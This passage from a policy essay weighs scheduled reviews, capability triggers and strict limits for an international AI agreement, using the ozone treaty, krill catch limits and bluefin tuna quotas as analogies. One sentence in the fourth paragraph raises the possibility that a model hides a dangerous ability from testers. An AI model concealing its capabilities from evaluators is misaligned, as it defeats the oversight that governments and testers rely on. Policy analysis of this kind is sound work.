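Some of these problems disappear if the agreement relies only on scheduled dates. Governments wouldn't have to agree in advance on a number that indicates the danger, and developers would have no published threshold to stay below. Reviewers could consider everything they knew, including evidence that no test measures. The ozone treaty succeeded this way, with scheduled cuts and regular expert advice.

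Reviews can also be frequent. A capability trigger depends on scheduled tests, so a review every three months whose decisions took effect in 28 days would match the 110-day lag in the illustration. But it would then be up to supporters of a restriction to win 14 votes before it began, while the developer's government lobbied against it. The case for relying on scheduled reviews alone is therefore strongest among governments that trust each other to act quickly.

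Governments that distrust each other may prefer a trigger without reviews. Each review gives them a chance to weaken the agreement or block it over an unrelated dispute, as the chemical weapons conferences showed. The total krill limit has avoided this, but a limit on training compute would go out of date, unlike the krill tonnage.

Scheduled reviews and triggers both depend on noticing the danger in time, which is one argument for strict limits from the start. Testers may miss an ability, a model may hide it, or someone may steal the weights during the 110 days before restrictions apply. Another argument is that inspectors can check for a banned training run more easily than they can measure what a finished model can do. But governments that doubt the danger may refuse to join an agreement that starts with strict limits.

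Strict limits are also compatible with the combined design, because an agreement can start with tight rules and relax them at its reviews. The history of bluefin tuna gives some support to this order. The estimated Atlantic and Mediterranean catch fell from about 63,000 tonnes in 2007 to 12,000 in 2011, after governments cut quotas severely. They adopted the formula only in 2022, once the eastern stock had recovered. Pacific bluefin, which had fallen to 2.6 percent of its historic population, also went through a rebuilding plan before governments adopted its formula. In both oceans, governments acted only after decades of overfishing, and the stocks could still recover because enough fish were left to breed.
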